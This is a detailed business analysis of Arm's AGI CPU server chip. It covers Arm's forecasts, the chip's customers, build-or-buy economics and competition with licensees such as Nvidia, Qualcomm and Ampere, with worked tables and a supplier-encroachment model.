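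Qualcomm's results on the same day support Arm's explanation that expensive memory held back phone royalties. Wheatley reports that Qualcomm's phone chip sales fell 26%, even though it had raised its prices.

Net profit fell 45% to $130 million, according to 凤凰网. Revenue rose 27% and operating profit rose 23% to $201 million, so the fall must have come from items outside Arm's operations, such as tax or changes in the value of its investments. Those investments added $128 million in the previous quarter, lifting net profit well above operating profit. Adjusted net profit rose 36% to $566 million.

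Arm forecast revenue of $1.49 billion to $1.59 billion for October to December, with a midpoint only slightly above the $1.53 billion analysts expected. According to AlphaSense, Arm expected licence revenue to grow by a little over 50% again and royalties by a low single-digit percentage. The pattern that disappointed investors would therefore continue for at least one more quarter.

The shares fell after the announcement despite Arm's increased confidence in the AGI CPU. The drop was about 3.5%, according to 羅, or more than 4%, according to 每日经济新闻's *Arm盘后跌超4%* (2026). Goldman Sachs kept its price target at $160. Other factors also affected the shares. AMD had beaten forecasts the day before, which may have raised expectations, and Wheatley describes investors as increasingly worried about whether AI spending could last. The shares had fallen in May because investors doubted Arm's supply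 of chips, whereas in November the weakness was in the older business, which has to fund Arm's expansion until chip sales bring in enough profit.

### Whether sales can reach $15 billion

When Arm launched the chip, Child told investors to expect about $1 billion in sales in FY2028. He said sales would roughly double in each of the next two years, then perhaps slightly more than double in the third. That gives $2 billion in FY2029, $4 billion in FY2030 and a little over $8 billion in FY2031, far below the $15 billion he forecast. To go from $1 billion to $15 billion in three years, sales would have to multiply by about 2.5 each year.

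The November forecast closes most of this gap. The table shows how much the result depends on the starting point.

| Chip sales in FY2028 | FY2029 if sales double | FY2030 if sales double | FY2031 if sales double | Yearly growth needed for $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion | 147% |
| $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $12.0 billion | 115% |
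| $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion | $7.6 billion | $15.2 billion | 99% |

For three doublings to reach $15 billion, sales in FY2028 must be at least $1.875 billion. Arm's forecast of up to $2 billion covers both FY2027 and FY2028, so even at the top of that forecast, sales in January to March 2027 could be no more than $125 million. That is plausible for a first quarter of deliveries. But the simplest path to Arm's long-term target requires roughly what Arm presented as the best outcome for its first two years.

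This also explains why better near-term news did not raise the target. The original forecast started too low for the growth Child described, but a start near $1.9 billion is consistent with it. Child told analysts in July that Arm had higher internal targets. He also said that Arm's sales could be much higher if it kept the same market share and the market reached $220 billion instead of $100 billion. A 15% share of the larger market would be $33 billion. Arm did not adopt that figure, and Child said the company was concentrating on reaching $2 billion first.

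Arm would need to gain market share quickly under its original forecast. If data center CPU sales grow at a constant annual rate from $24 billion in FY2026 to $100 billion in FY2031, they will be about $42 billion in FY2028. Sales of $1.9 billion would give Arm 4.5% of the market that year, and $15 billion would give it 15% in FY2031. Arm would have to more than triple its share while AMD, Intel and its own licensees also competed for the growth. If AMD's estimate of $220 billion is right, $15 billion would be only about 7% of the market, so the target looks much easier to reach from the demand side.

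Supply is the harder part of reaching the forecast. Gary Mobley of StoneX asked in July whether Arm had allowed for the shortages in its $15 billion figure. Haas said that the forecast reflected Arm's view of supply in March and that supply had since become an issue in several areas. Arm still left the forecast unchanged, expecting a larger market to help. Child thought supply would remain tight through FY2028 and then improve. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory capacity by even more.

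If each dollar of Arm's chip sales keeps needing the same amount of silicon, Arm would need almost eight times as many wafers to go from $1.9 billion to $15 billion in sales. Total capacity would at most double, so Arm's share of it would have to rise at least about fourfold. In March Hayes reassured investors that Arm's orders were small for its suppliers. By FY2031 Arm would be asking for a much larger allocation, probably competing with companies that had ordered in volume for years.

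### How many chips the forecast requires

The number of chips Arm has to make depends on their price as well as its revenue. Arm has not published a price, and it will differ between customers. The estimate of just under $2,000 came from Drew Henry, who runs Arm's business in cars and robots. At $2,000 each, Arm would have to sell 500,000 chips to reach $1 billion in sales and 950,000 to reach $1.9 billion.

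Henry also expected later generations to cost more. The transcript of the session with Haas quotes him as saying that prices would rise by "$50, maybe $75, maybe even double", depending on the number of cores. A $50 increase on a $2,000 chip would be trivial next to a doubling, so he almost certainly meant 50% and 75%.

| Average price in FY2031 | Chips needed for $15 billion | Compared with 950,000 chips in FY2028 |
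|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (no increase) | 7.5 million | 7.9 times as many |
| $3,000 (50% higher) | 5.0 million | 5.3 times as many |
| $3,500 (75% higher) | 4.3 million | 4.5 times as many |
| $4,000 (double) | 3.75 million | 3.9 times as many |

The $24 billion that data centers were spending on CPUs at the launch in 2026 would buy 12 million chips at $2,000 each. Without higher prices, Arm would have to sell well over half that number in FY2031 to meet its forecast. If its average price doubled, it would have to sell less than a third of that number. Henry may also have meant an increase with each generation. Arm could be selling its third generation by then, and two increases of 50% would raise the price to $4,500 and reduce the number of chips needed to about 3.3 million.

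Higher prices help less with supply than this suggests, because Arm expects to charge more mainly for chips with more cores, which take up more silicon. A 136-core chip at $2,000 works out to about $15 per core. If Arm sold a 272-core chip for $4,000, it would earn the same amount per core and would still have to make about a billion cores to reach $15 billion. A newer manufacturing process would fit more cores on each wafer, but those wafers usually cost more. Fewer, larger chips would need somewhat less packaging and testing, so the number of wafers would be the main limit.

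Arm estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data center will need 120 million cores once agents are common. At that rate, a billion cores would supply every CPU in about 8.5 gigawatts of capacity. At today's 30 million cores per gigawatt, they would fill 34 gigawatts. Not all of Arm's sales depend on new AI data centers, because it can also sell to ordinary data centers and customers will replace old processors. Still, the gap between 8.5 and 34 gigawatts shows how much the chip forecast depends on Arm's expectation that AI agents will need far more CPUs.

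Arm promised a more detailed forecast of chip revenue and margins with its results for October to December 2026. By then it should have a clearer idea of its supply for FY2028, and investors will be able to see whether it still qualifies the $2 billion figure with "up to".

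## Which companies buy a finished chip and which design their own

A company that wants an Arm-based server processor can design one from licensed technology or buy one from a chip seller. Designing a chip costs a lot upfront but avoids the seller's margin on every unit. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use enough processors to justify the upfront cost, while most of the AGI CPU's announced customers do not. Meta fits neither group neatly, because it is a hyperscaler that already designs accelerators but chose to develop its CPU with Arm.

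### The build-or-buy calculation

Designing a chip is cheaper than buying one if

N × (P − c − r) > F

where N is the number of chips the company will use, P is the price of a finished chip, c is the cost of making one, r is the royalty to Arm and F is the cost of the design, including engineers, software tools and test chips.

Suppose a finished chip sells for $2,000, about the price Arm suggested for the AGI CPU. At a 40% margin, it costs $1,200 to make. A company that starts from a compute subsystem also owes Arm about 10%, or $200 if the contract values the chip at $2,000. It saves $600 per chip by making its own instead of buying.

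The design cost is harder to determine because companies rarely publish it. Arm's cost for the AGI CPU is also unknown, so the table uses three assumed amounts. The last two columns convert the number of chips into data center capacity, the first using Arm's estimate of CPU cores per gigawatt today and the second using the number Arm expects once agents are common.

| Assumed design cost | Chips needed to recover it | Capacity at 30 million cores per gigawatt | Capacity at 120 million cores per gigawatt |
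|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 167,000 | 0.8 GW | 0.2 GW |
| $300 million | 500,000 | 2.3 GW | 0.6 GW |
| $500 million | 833,000 | 3.8 GW | 0.9 GW |

At today's ratio, a company with a $300 million design would have to fill more than two gigawatts of data centers with its chip before the next generation, which needs a new design, replaced it. Very few companies build that much data center capacity.

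If Arm is right about agents, about half a gigawatt would be enough. The growth Arm expects in CPU demand would therefore give it more customers for a finished chip, but would also give the largest of them more reason to design their own. Awad acknowledged this in the session with Haas, saying that such large numbers change the calculation of whether to build a chip at all.

Arm can respond with discounts, and it has said that prices will depend on volume. If it charged a large buyer $1,700 per chip and the other amounts stayed the same, the buyer's saving from designing its own chip would fall to $300 each. The buyer would then need a million chips to recover $300 million.

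### Time, engineers and fit

Arm has spent years making it cheaper to design a server chip. Awad recalled that before 2019, Arm gave customers designing these chips a big document and a phone number. That year it launched its Neoverse server cores, and its compute subsystems (CSS) later reduced the work further. The first CSS customer told Arm it had saved about 80 person-years of engineering compared with using separate designs. Another had production chips running Linux less than 18 months after receiving the CSS, including manufacturing time.

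If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, including tools and overheads, the 80 person-years saved by using a CSS would cost $32 million. On a $2,000 chip, the CSS royalty is about $100 higher than the royalty for a core. A company that needed more than 320,000 chips would pay more in extra royalties than it saved in engineering. Microsoft uses a CSS for its Cobalt chips anyway, which suggests that it values the time saved or has negotiated a better rate.

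Even 18 months is a long wait for a company that needs CPUs now. At Haas's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, leaving 1% of a one-gigawatt data center idle would waste $100 million a year. At today's ratio, saving $600 per chip would total only $132 million for the whole gigawatt, before any design costs. An operator could avoid the idle time by buying x86 processors, but they would use more power and might need to be replaced early.

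Good chip designers are also scarce, and those working on a CPU are not available to work on an accelerator. Data centers spend far more on accelerators than on CPUs, so a company with one strong design team would usually save more by designing its own accelerators and avoiding a supplier's margin on them.

A company that designs both its CPU and its accelerator can fit them to each other, for example by choosing the CPU's core count, memory and connection to suit the accelerator. Awad told investors that companies design their own processors mainly for this kind of advantage. Google does this with Axion, its Arm-based CPU, which is the head node in its latest TPU systems, according to Arm's July letter to shareholders.

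A company can make a different choice for each chip. Awad described a hyperscaler that licenses individual designs for an accelerator, uses a CSS for a chiplet closely tied to that accelerator, and buys finished CPUs for other work. All three can run the same software. A company that designs its own head node could still be a customer for racks that run agents' tools.

### Meta's partnership with Arm

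Meta (2026) announced on the day of the launch that it would develop several generations of CPUs with Arm because its data centers were outgrowing traditional CPUs. It plans to use the AGI CPU for its apps and alongside MTIA, the accelerator it designs itself. In the announcement, Meta does not disclose the number of chips, the price, the delivery dates, what it pays towards development or who owns the results.

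MTIA shows that Meta can design a complicated chip, so Awad's statement that Meta was not in a position to build a CPU probably reflects its priorities more than its ability. Meta could also afford the design cost in the table. Working with Arm gives Meta a say in the CPU while its own designers work on accelerators, and other buyers help pay for the design.

In return, Meta gives up exclusive use of the chip, which Arm sells to anyone. This would matter more to Amazon, which rents its processors to customers and wants them to be better than other clouds' processors. Meta mostly uses its servers to run its own apps, so it loses little if another company has the same CPU.

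Meta benefits if other companies adopt the chip, because server makers can then produce more of the same equipment. It promised to publish its board and rack designs through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a group in which companies share data center hardware designs. At OCP's October meeting, Arm (2026) presented Meta's rack design, Yosemite YV5, as part of the equipment that other buyers could reuse. This shows that Meta was preparing to install the chip in quantity, but not how many it will buy.

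### What the other customers have committed to

In its launch announcement, Arm named eight customers besides Meta and said they would deploy the chip. Its launch blog said only that each was working with Arm on deployment. Haas told investors that these companies were not just evaluating the chip and that Arm was "going to have backlog from" all of them, meaning unfilled orders. None of the eight disclosed an order size at the launch.

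The customers' own statements, which Arm collected on its website, differ in how firmly they mention using the chip.

| Customer | Business | What it said about the AGI CPU at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI models and services | Will play an important role in its infrastructure, coordinating AI work |
| SK Telecom | South Korean telecoms operator | Is part of the AI data center infrastructure it is expanding into |
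| Rebellions | Accelerators | Is combining it with its own accelerators in new servers |
| Positron | Accelerators | Sees an opportunity to combine it with its own accelerators |
| Cloudflare | A worldwide network that delivers and protects websites | Needs efficient equipment, which it says the chip provides |
| SAP | Business software | Extends what SAP has achieved with Amazon's Graviton |
| Cerebras | Accelerators | Is a positive step for the industry and for customers |

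OpenAI made the clearest statement of the seven. It runs AI models at a very large scale, so it could probably use enough CPUs to justify its own design, but buying a finished chip gets it head nodes sooner. Cerebras praised the idea of pairing accelerators with efficient CPUs but did not say it would buy Arm's.

The accelerator companies have little reason to design a CPU. If Positron sold 80,000 accelerators with one CPU for every eight, it would need 10,000 CPUs. Designing its own would save $600 per chip, or $6 million in total, far less than the smallest design cost in the table. Even with one CPU for every two accelerators, it would save only $24 million.

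Their orders also depend on how well their own accelerators sell. Cerebras, Positron and Rebellions will need few head nodes if data centers choose Nvidia's accelerators instead. Some of their demand also overlaps with other customers' demand. SK Telecom plans to use Rebellions' accelerators with the AGI CPU, so both companies' plans could include the same chip, which Arm would sell only once.

By October, Rebellions had shown a working server that combines the AGI CPU with its Rebel100 accelerators, as Arm reported from the OCP meeting. FuriosaAI, another accelerator company, had only endorsed the chip in March but had now demonstrated it with its RNGD accelerators. In FuriosaAI's system, the accelerators read the user's request and generate the answer, while the CPU runs the agents and their tools. The CPU's memory also adds room for the text an agent has to keep track of. These demonstrations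 are better evidence of interest than the launch statements, though a company can build one with a handful of chips.

Cloudflare, SAP and F5 want the chip for other reasons. Awad told investors that Cloudflare was too small to design its own processor but wanted the lower running costs of Arm-based servers. SAP has moved its HANA database to Amazon's Graviton and plans to keep using Graviton. It also runs its own data centers, partly because rules in Europe and elsewhere restrict where some data can go, and it wants similar efficiency in those data centers.

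F5, which makes networking equipment, would save on software as well as electricity. Makers of such equipment often use Arm processors in their cheaper models because the processors need little power. According to Awad, no suitable Arm chip was for sale for the expensive models, so manufacturers used another type of processor in those and maintained two versions of their software. With the AGI CPU, F5 could maintain one version. It would not need to buy hundreds of thousands of chips to get this benefit, but it would lose part of the benefit if it switched back to x86.

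Oracle's cloud business endorsed the chip in March, calling the launch an important milestone, and Arm has since named it as a customer. Arm has not said publicly which companies have placed purchase orders, or for how many chips.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Arm's launch announcement included friendly statements from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none of them contained a promise to buy the AGI CPU.

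James Hamilton, a senior engineer at Amazon, congratulated Arm on its partnership with Amazon and praised Amazon's own Graviton chips, but did not mention the AGI CPU. Graviton supplied most of the computing capacity that Amazon's cloud added in 2025. Google described its own Axion processors and said that Arm's chip could bring new capabilities "across the industry", but did not say that Google would use it. Microsoft said that the AGI CPU and Arm's continued investment in compute subsystems strengthened the Arm ecosystem, and called its own Cobalt chips a key part of its cloud.

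The three companies have good reasons to be polite, because they depend on Arm for future designs and benefit if more programmers write software for Arm processors. Their statements show that they did not object publicly at the launch, but the statements are not evidence of demand. Microsoft may have mentioned compute subsystems to remind Arm that it wants continued investment in designs it can license.

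All three have since expanded their own chips:

- Amazon plans to install tens of millions of Graviton5 cores for agents. Graviton5 has 192 cores, twice as many as its predecessor, and Arm credits it with up to 25% more performance.
- Google previewed a second Arm-based server processor before the launch, and has since called Axion a core part of its AI infrastructure.
- Microsoft has made servers with Cobalt 200 more widely available to its cloud customers, as Haas said on Arm's July earnings call.

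Amazon's plan shows how the build-or-buy calculation works at this scale. A total of 20 million to 90 million cores would be roughly 100,000 to 470,000 Graviton5 chips. If the saving per chip rises in proportion to the number of cores, it is about $850, and Amazon would save $90 million to $400 million. That could pay for much or all of a new design, before counting the Graviton5 chips Amazon installs for ordinary cloud customers.

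According to Arm, Google had also moved more than 30,000 of its applications to Arm processors by November 2025, including Gmail and YouTube, and intended to move most of its more than 100,000 applications. This work would be just as useful on the AGI CPU, so it does not tie Google to Axion. But a company that already has a suitable processor of its own gains little by paying Arm's margin for a similar one.

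Arm's updates since the launch give no sign that any of the three has changed its plans. A shortage is the most likely reason for one of them to buy the AGI CPU, but buying it would help only if Arm had chips to spare.

### Arm's share of the hyperscalers' processors

The success of these in-house chips explains most of Arm's rise in data centers. In November 2025, Arm expected to supply the technology for nearly half of the CPUs that the top hyperscalers deployed that year. In June 2026, Arm said its share had passed 50% (Wang, 2026, *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud*). By Arm's latest figures, which 凤凰网 published in November 2026, its share at the top hyperscalers was 15% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, and will exceed 60% by the end of 2026.

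These figures come from Arm, which describes them variously as shares of CPUs deployed, computing capacity or the server market. A jump from 15% to more than 50% in one year is most plausible as a share of new servers, because hyperscalers keep their servers for several years. For example, a hyperscaler might buy the same number of servers every year and keep each for five years. If Arm's share of those purchases was 15% from 2022 to 2024, 50% in 2025 and 60% in 2026, 31% of the hyperscaler's servers would have Arm processors at the end of 2026. The real proportion could be higher, because hyperscalers have been buying more servers each year.

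Arm's forecast share of more than 60% includes processors that hyperscalers buy as well as those they design. Arm bases the forecast on Axion, Graviton, Cobalt and Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia sells its Arm-based CPUs with its accelerators. Hyperscalers already buy finished Arm-based chips from another company when those chips come with accelerators they want.

Licensees will probably keep supplying far more Arm cores than Arm itself. They shipped 500 million Neoverse cores in the nine months before Arm's July results. If Arm sold 950,000 AGI CPUs in FY2028, near the top of its forecast, it would ship about 130 million cores that year.

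### Whether smaller clouds can catch up

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer cloud customers efficient Arm processors that they design themselves and do not sell to smaller cloud providers. The AGI CPU closely resembles Microsoft's Cobalt 200, so a smaller provider could buy it and offer similar performance without a chip design team.

The smaller cloud would still pay more, but the difference per core is small. A saving of $600 on a 136-core chip that lasts five years is less than $1 per core per year, before subtracting the hyperscaler's design costs. The AGI CPU is rated at about 1.7 watts less per core than AMD's EPYC 9755. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would save about $1.20 per core per year in electricity if both chips ran at full power all the time. A smaller cloud could therefore save about as much by moving from x86 to the AGI CPU as it would by then designing its own chip.

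A finished chip also makes it easier for customers to leave a hyperscaler. A company whose software runs on Graviton could move it to a smaller cloud with AGI CPUs. Until now, it would often have had to adapt the software for x86 first. Amazon can still compete on price, reliability and services such as databases, so few customers are likely to leave because of the processor alone.

The hyperscalers keep two other advantages for now. Their chips are already in use, while many smaller clouds may have to wait for the AGI CPU because supply is short and Arm is concentrating on the largest buyers. Buying an AGI CPU also does not give a smaller cloud Google's combination of Axion and TPUs. The three companies will probably face the most pressure in ordinary computing, where customers can compare prices easily and do not need a particular accelerator.

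### Whether Meta could design its own CPU later

Meta has committed to more than one generation of the AGI CPU, so it is unlikely to stop buying the chip soon. But the partnership also makes it easier for Meta to stop eventually, because its engineers are learning what the company needs from a server CPU and how to build racks around one.

Meta has also done much of the software work. Sharbani Roy, who runs AI services at Arm, said Meta's developers share a single code base, so all of them can use one team's improvements. Haas recalled a Meta executive saying that the power savings from moving to Arm were too large to ignore. Once Meta's software runs well on the AGI CPU, it should need little further work to run on an Arm-based chip that Meta designs itself.

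Under the formula, Arm could charge Meta up to c + r + F/N per chip before Meta would save money by designing its own. With a design cost of $300 million, a company that needed 220,000 chips for one gigawatt, at today's ratio of cores per gigawatt, could pay up to about $2,760 each. At 120 million cores per gigawatt, it would need 880,000 chips, and the limit would fall to about $1,740. Meta could then demand a discount from a $2,000 price even if it didn't really want to design a CPU.

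If Meta did leave and licensed a compute subsystem, Arm would earn a royalty of about $200 on each chip instead of $800 in gross profit. Arm can make this less likely by designing later versions of the AGI CPU to work better with Meta's accelerators. Awad told investors that most of the AGI CPU's AI data center customers were already licensees, and that many of those building accelerators used Arm's technology for connecting chips. Arm could therefore improve both ends of the link between its CPU and a customer's accelerator. But the more Arm tailored the CPU to Meta, the less it would resemble the general-purpose chip that Arm wants to sell to everyone else.

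## Chip sellers that license from Arm and now compete with it

In June 2026, three months after Arm launched the AGI CPU, its lead partner Meta agreed to buy server CPUs from Qualcomm as well. Qualcomm pays Arm royalties as a licensee, and the two now compete for the business of Arm's best-known chip customer. Nvidia and Ampere also license from Arm and sell server processors to other companies.

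| | Arm AGI CPU | Nvidia Vera | Qualcomm Dragonfly C1000 | AmpereOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | Up to 136 | 88 | More than 250 | Up to 192 |
| Designer of the cores | Arm | Nvidia | Qualcomm | Ampere |
| Licence from Arm | None needed | Architecture | Architecture | Architecture |
| Commercial deliveries | Planned for January to March 2027 | Under way | Planned for 2028 | Under way |

All three licensees design their own cores for these chips, so they normally pay the lower royalty and don't have to wait for Arm to finish a new core. Arm therefore has less power over them than over Microsoft, which builds its server chips from Arm's cores but doesn't sell the chips.

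### Nvidia and Vera

Nvidia sells its Vera CPU as the head node for its accelerators and as a separate processor. Its previous server CPU, Grace, used Arm's Neoverse V2 cores. Nvidia designed its own core, Olympus, for Vera, according to heise online's *Nvidia aims to become the largest processor provider*. Arm could not easily stop Nvidia from using its technology, because Nvidia kept a 20-year Arm licence when its attempt to buy Arm failed in 2022.

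Each Vera core gets about 13.6 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than twice as much as a core in the AGI CPU. The AGI CPU has 48 more cores, so it can run more small jobs at once, while Vera probably suits jobs that need a lot of data. Nvidia delivered its first Vera systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle, heise online reports. OpenAI is also an AGI CPU customer, and Arm has announced that the chip is coming to Oracle's cloud.

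Nvidia is far ahead in sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors to expect "nearly $20 billion in total CPU revenue" in the fiscal year that ends in January 2027. Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Become The Worlds Leading CPU Supplier* takes this to mean only processors sold separately. Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU* counts all Grace and Vera processors, which fits the word "total" better, and quotes an analyst who considers the forecast realistic. On that reading, some of the $20 billion comes from processors bought together with Nvidia's accelerators, sales that Arm's chip has little chance of winning. Even so, Arm expects at most $2 billion from the AGI CPU over two years.

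Arm also benefits from Nvidia's processor sales through royalties. If those sales were $20 billion a year, each percentage point of royalty would bring Arm $200 million. A 1.75% royalty would bring in $350 million, which equals the gross profit on $1 billion of AGI CPU sales at a 35% margin. Nvidia's actual rate is not public, and a processor sold inside a larger system may be valued differently under its contract.

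Nvidia has shown no sign of moving away from Arm since March. By July it had put Vera into production and introduced RTX Spark, a PC chip built from an Arm compute subsystem, as Haas told analysts on Arm's July call. In November Nvidia announced that it had shipped its first racks combining Vera with its new Rubin accelerators. However, Jensen Huang has resigned as Nvidia's chief executive (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Kress is running the company in the meantime, and a new chief executive may take a different view of Arm.

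### Qualcomm and the Dragonfly C1000

Qualcomm (2026) presented the Dragonfly C1000 at its investor day in June. The chip will use Qualcomm's own Oryon cores, run at more than 5 GHz and connect to other parts through PCIe 7, one generation newer than the AGI CPU's PCIe 6. Qualcomm plans separate versions for agents, general-purpose servers and head nodes. Haas told analysts in July that the AGI CPU was a great fit for the same three uses and already had customers in each.

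Qualcomm estimates that the C1000 will do more than twice as much work per watt as competing server processors. It based this on specifications for a chip two years from sale, and competitors will have newer products by then. SemiAccurate complained in *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) that Qualcomm had described the chip only in vague terms, and called its use of one thread per core a curious choice for servers. Arm's AGI CPU also uses one thread per core.

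The agreement with Meta covers several generations. Qualcomm (2026) expects to begin production in the second half of 2028 and says the C1000 will power Meta's next-generation server fleet. ServeTheHome's *Qualcomm Investor Day 2026 Data Center Announcements CPUs AI Accelerators and More* called this a big deal because Meta had appeared on stage at Arm's launch. Neither Arm nor Qualcomm has disclosed how many chips Meta will buy.

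Meta may want both Arm's and Qualcomm's chips. It could use Arm's next to its own accelerators and Qualcomm's in ordinary servers, or buy from both so that a shortage at one does less damage. Either way, it can use each supplier to negotiate a lower price from the other. The C1000 will arrive too late to take many sales from the first AGI CPU, but it will compete with the second and third, which Arm needs for most of its $15 billion forecast.

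Arm and Qualcomm also rely on some of the same server makers. Wccftech's *Arm Doubles AGI CPU Revenue Forecast to 2 Billion by 2028* reports that ASRock, Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro were taking orders for AGI CPU systems. Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro are also among the more than 35 companies backing Qualcomm's data center plans.

In September Qualcomm also agreed to supply Amazon with customized chips and optical connections over several generations (Qualcomm, 2026). Amazon already designs its own CPU, so the deal probably doesn't include the C1000. But it gives Qualcomm a second hyperscaler as a data center customer before Qualcomm's server CPU is ready.

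### Ampere

Ampere sells processors for cloud companies and businesses with their own data centers, which Arm also wants to reach. Its older Altra chips used Arm's Neoverse N1 cores under a core licence, and its AmpereOne chips use cores Ampere designed under an architecture licence. Oracle has rented out Ampere-based cloud servers for years, so the AGI CPU's arrival in Oracle's cloud could take business from Ampere.

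SoftBank owns Ampere and most of Arm. If a customer chooses an AGI CPU over an AmpereOne at the same price and margin, SoftBank ends up with nearly the same profit, while Arm's other shareholders gain because they own none of Ampere. SoftBank's ownership makes Ampere the licensee least likely to complain in public or to leave Arm. SoftBank might still decide that it doesn't need two general-purpose Arm server processors.

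Awad told investors in March that the AGI CPU was "really the only offering" for companies wanting to run Neoverse-based servers on their own premises. Ampere's Altra and Nvidia's Grace also use Neoverse cores, so his claim was true only of Arm's newer cores. Haas's July list of companies building AI infrastructure on Arm-based CPUs included Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Qualcomm but not Ampere.

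### How Arm could favor its own chip

Arm could withhold a new core from licensees until its own chip was on sale. A year's delay would put the AGI CPU a generation ahead of every chip that used licensed cores, but it would also delay Arm's royalties on that core by a year. Licensees who pay for access to current designs would have good reason to cancel. So far, licensees have not had to wait. Microsoft's Cobalt 200, which uses the same type of core as the AGI CPU, became generally available in Microsoft's cloud before Arm began commercial deliveries. Arm has also announced a newer subsystem for licensees, Neoverse CSS N4.

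Withholding Arm's core designs would have little effect on newer chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm or Ampere. These companies still need the details of each new version of Arm's instruction set, which Arm could give to its own engineers first. But programmers have little reason to use new instructions until many computers support them, so Arm also benefits when its rivals adopt them quickly.

Arm could also use what it knows about customers' plans to compete with them. A licensee may tell Arm years ahead how many cores its next chip will have, and Arm could then design a better chip or approach the licensee's customers. Arm has warned shareholders that licensees who fear this could withhold their plans. Arm would then find it harder to design cores that suit them.

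Haas described a related advantage in March. Arm regularly discusses its future designs with companies that do not license from it, because their software has to run on Arm processors. "We're having conversations all the time with people like a Meta or an SAP," Haas said, adding that these could lead to a deal like Meta's. Arm therefore used its position as a supplier to find buyers that its licensees might also have served. There is no public evidence that it also used a licensee's confidential plans for the AGI CPU.

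If Arm raised its royalty on a competitor's $2,000 processor from 5% to 10%, the competitor would have to take the extra $100 per chip out of its profit or add it to its price. Arm would receive that $100 on each chip still sold and might win some of the buyers the competitor lost. However, existing contracts fix most of Arm's expected data center royalties for the next five years, and a large increase at renewal would push licensees to look for alternatives. Arm's earlier rate increases applied to broad groups of products, and there is no sign of one aimed at a rival server chip since March.

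Slower technical support would be harder to prove. Suppose a licensee sells $1 billion of server chips a year at a 10% royalty, and poor support delays its next chip by three months, reducing its sales by $250 million. Arm would lose $25 million in royalties. At a 40% margin, it would earn that back by selling $62.5 million of its own chips, so it would profit from the delay if it captured more than a quarter of the lost sales. At a 5% royalty, it would need more than an eighth. Arm has little incentive to slow support while it cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, but the incentive will grow as supply improves.

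Arm could also slow a licensee down without intending to, because it has a limited number of engineers. In July Child said Arm was expanding its engineering teams to work on new architectures, compute subsystems and the AGI CPU family, and these projects may need the same people. Evidence that a licensee received less than its contract promised comes mainly from Qualcomm. In October a jury found that Arm had breached Qualcomm's architecture licence, though Qualcomm won only $2.

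Bundling is the most practical method for Arm, because many AGI CPU customers also license its designs. Suppose a company sells $1 billion of accelerators a year and needs 20,000 CPUs. If Arm cut its royalty on the accelerators by half a percentage point in return for the CPU order, the company would save $5 million, or $250 per CPU. Qualcomm would have to cut the price of a $2,000 processor by an eighth to match that. Arm would still make $16 million in gross profit on the CPUs at a 40% margin, but other licensees would soon ask for the same discount.

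No such offer has become public. Child said in July that Arm had improved its "commercial terms" for the AGI CPU, which could mean higher prices, deposits or something else. Nvidia has more to bundle than Arm, because customers want its accelerators and Arm has none to sell. Nvidia also controls the fast link to those accelerators. Haas said that Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program could let another company's Arm-based CPU connect to a Rubin accelerator, but that Arm had nothing to announce. Arm would need the cooperation of Nvidia, a competitor, to offer its customers that connection.

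### What Arm has said about safeguards

Arm could promise licensees that it will keep its chip business separate from its licensing business. It could stop its chip designers from seeing licensees' plans, release new designs to its own team and to licensees on the same day, and let an outside auditor check that it does both.

Arm's executives offered none of these promises when analysts raised the conflict at the March investor session. Haas said Arm had not taken the announcement lightly "relative to what it meant to the ecosystem", but this does not restrict what Arm can do. Arm made no commitment on the July earnings call either.

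Awad runs the business unit that licenses data center designs and also speaks for the AGI CPU, so any separation between the licensing and chip teams would have to start below him. By his account, Arm won Meta through one long sales effort in which licences and the finished chip were both steps.

Separation would also make Arm somewhat less efficient, because strict limits on sharing information would make it harder to reuse its subsystems in its own chips. Arm could still keep licensees' confidential plans away from the chip team while letting that team use Arm's own designs, which would address the most serious worry with a modest loss of efficiency.

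### When a supplier's own sales can help its customers

Customers can sometimes benefit when their supplier starts competing with them. In *The Bright Side of Supplier Encroachment* (2007), the economists Arya, Mittendorf and Sappington studied a manufacturer that sells to a retailer and can also sell directly to the public. They found that the manufacturer may cut its wholesale price once it sells directly, and that the retailer can earn a higher profit than before.

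The following example uses their model. The number of units that buyers want is 120 minus the price in dollars, so they want 30 units at $90. Production costs nothing. The manufacturer sets a wholesale price, then the retailer decides how much to order, and then the manufacturer decides how much to sell directly. Direct sales cost the manufacturer extra because it is worse at selling than the retailer.

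| | No direct sales | Direct sales cost $66 a unit | Direct sales cost $12 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | $60 | $49 | $58 |
| Units the retailer sells | 30 | 44 | 8 |
| Units the manufacturer sells directly | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Price to buyers | $90 | $71 | $62 |
| Manufacturer's profit | $1,800 | $2,181 | $2,964 |
| Retailer's profit | $900 | $968 | $32 |

Without direct sales, the manufacturer and the retailer each add a large margin, so the price is high and few people buy. If selling directly costs the manufacturer $66, it would rather have the retailer do most of the selling. It lowers the wholesale price to encourage a bigger order, and both companies earn more. If selling directly costs $12, the manufacturer can serve buyers almost as cheaply as the retailer can, so it takes most of the market and leaves the retailer with almost nothing.

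The order of decisions also matters, because a retailer that orders first can place a large order knowing that the manufacturer will respond by selling less itself. If both chose their quantities at the same time, a selling cost of $66 would lead to a wholesale price of $53.40. The retailer's profit would fall to about $697 and the manufacturer's to about $1,600, so both would be worse off than if the manufacturer had never sold directly.

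Arm's royalty is its closest equivalent to the wholesale price, but cutting it would have a much smaller effect. In the example without direct sales, the retailer pays the manufacturer two-thirds of the final price. A licensee pays Arm perhaps 5% or 10%, so halving a 10% royalty on a $2,000 processor would save the licensee only $100. Arm also agrees on most of its data center rates years in advance and orders wafers before it can know how many chips its licensees will make. While supply is short, a lower royalty would not let licensees sell many more chips.

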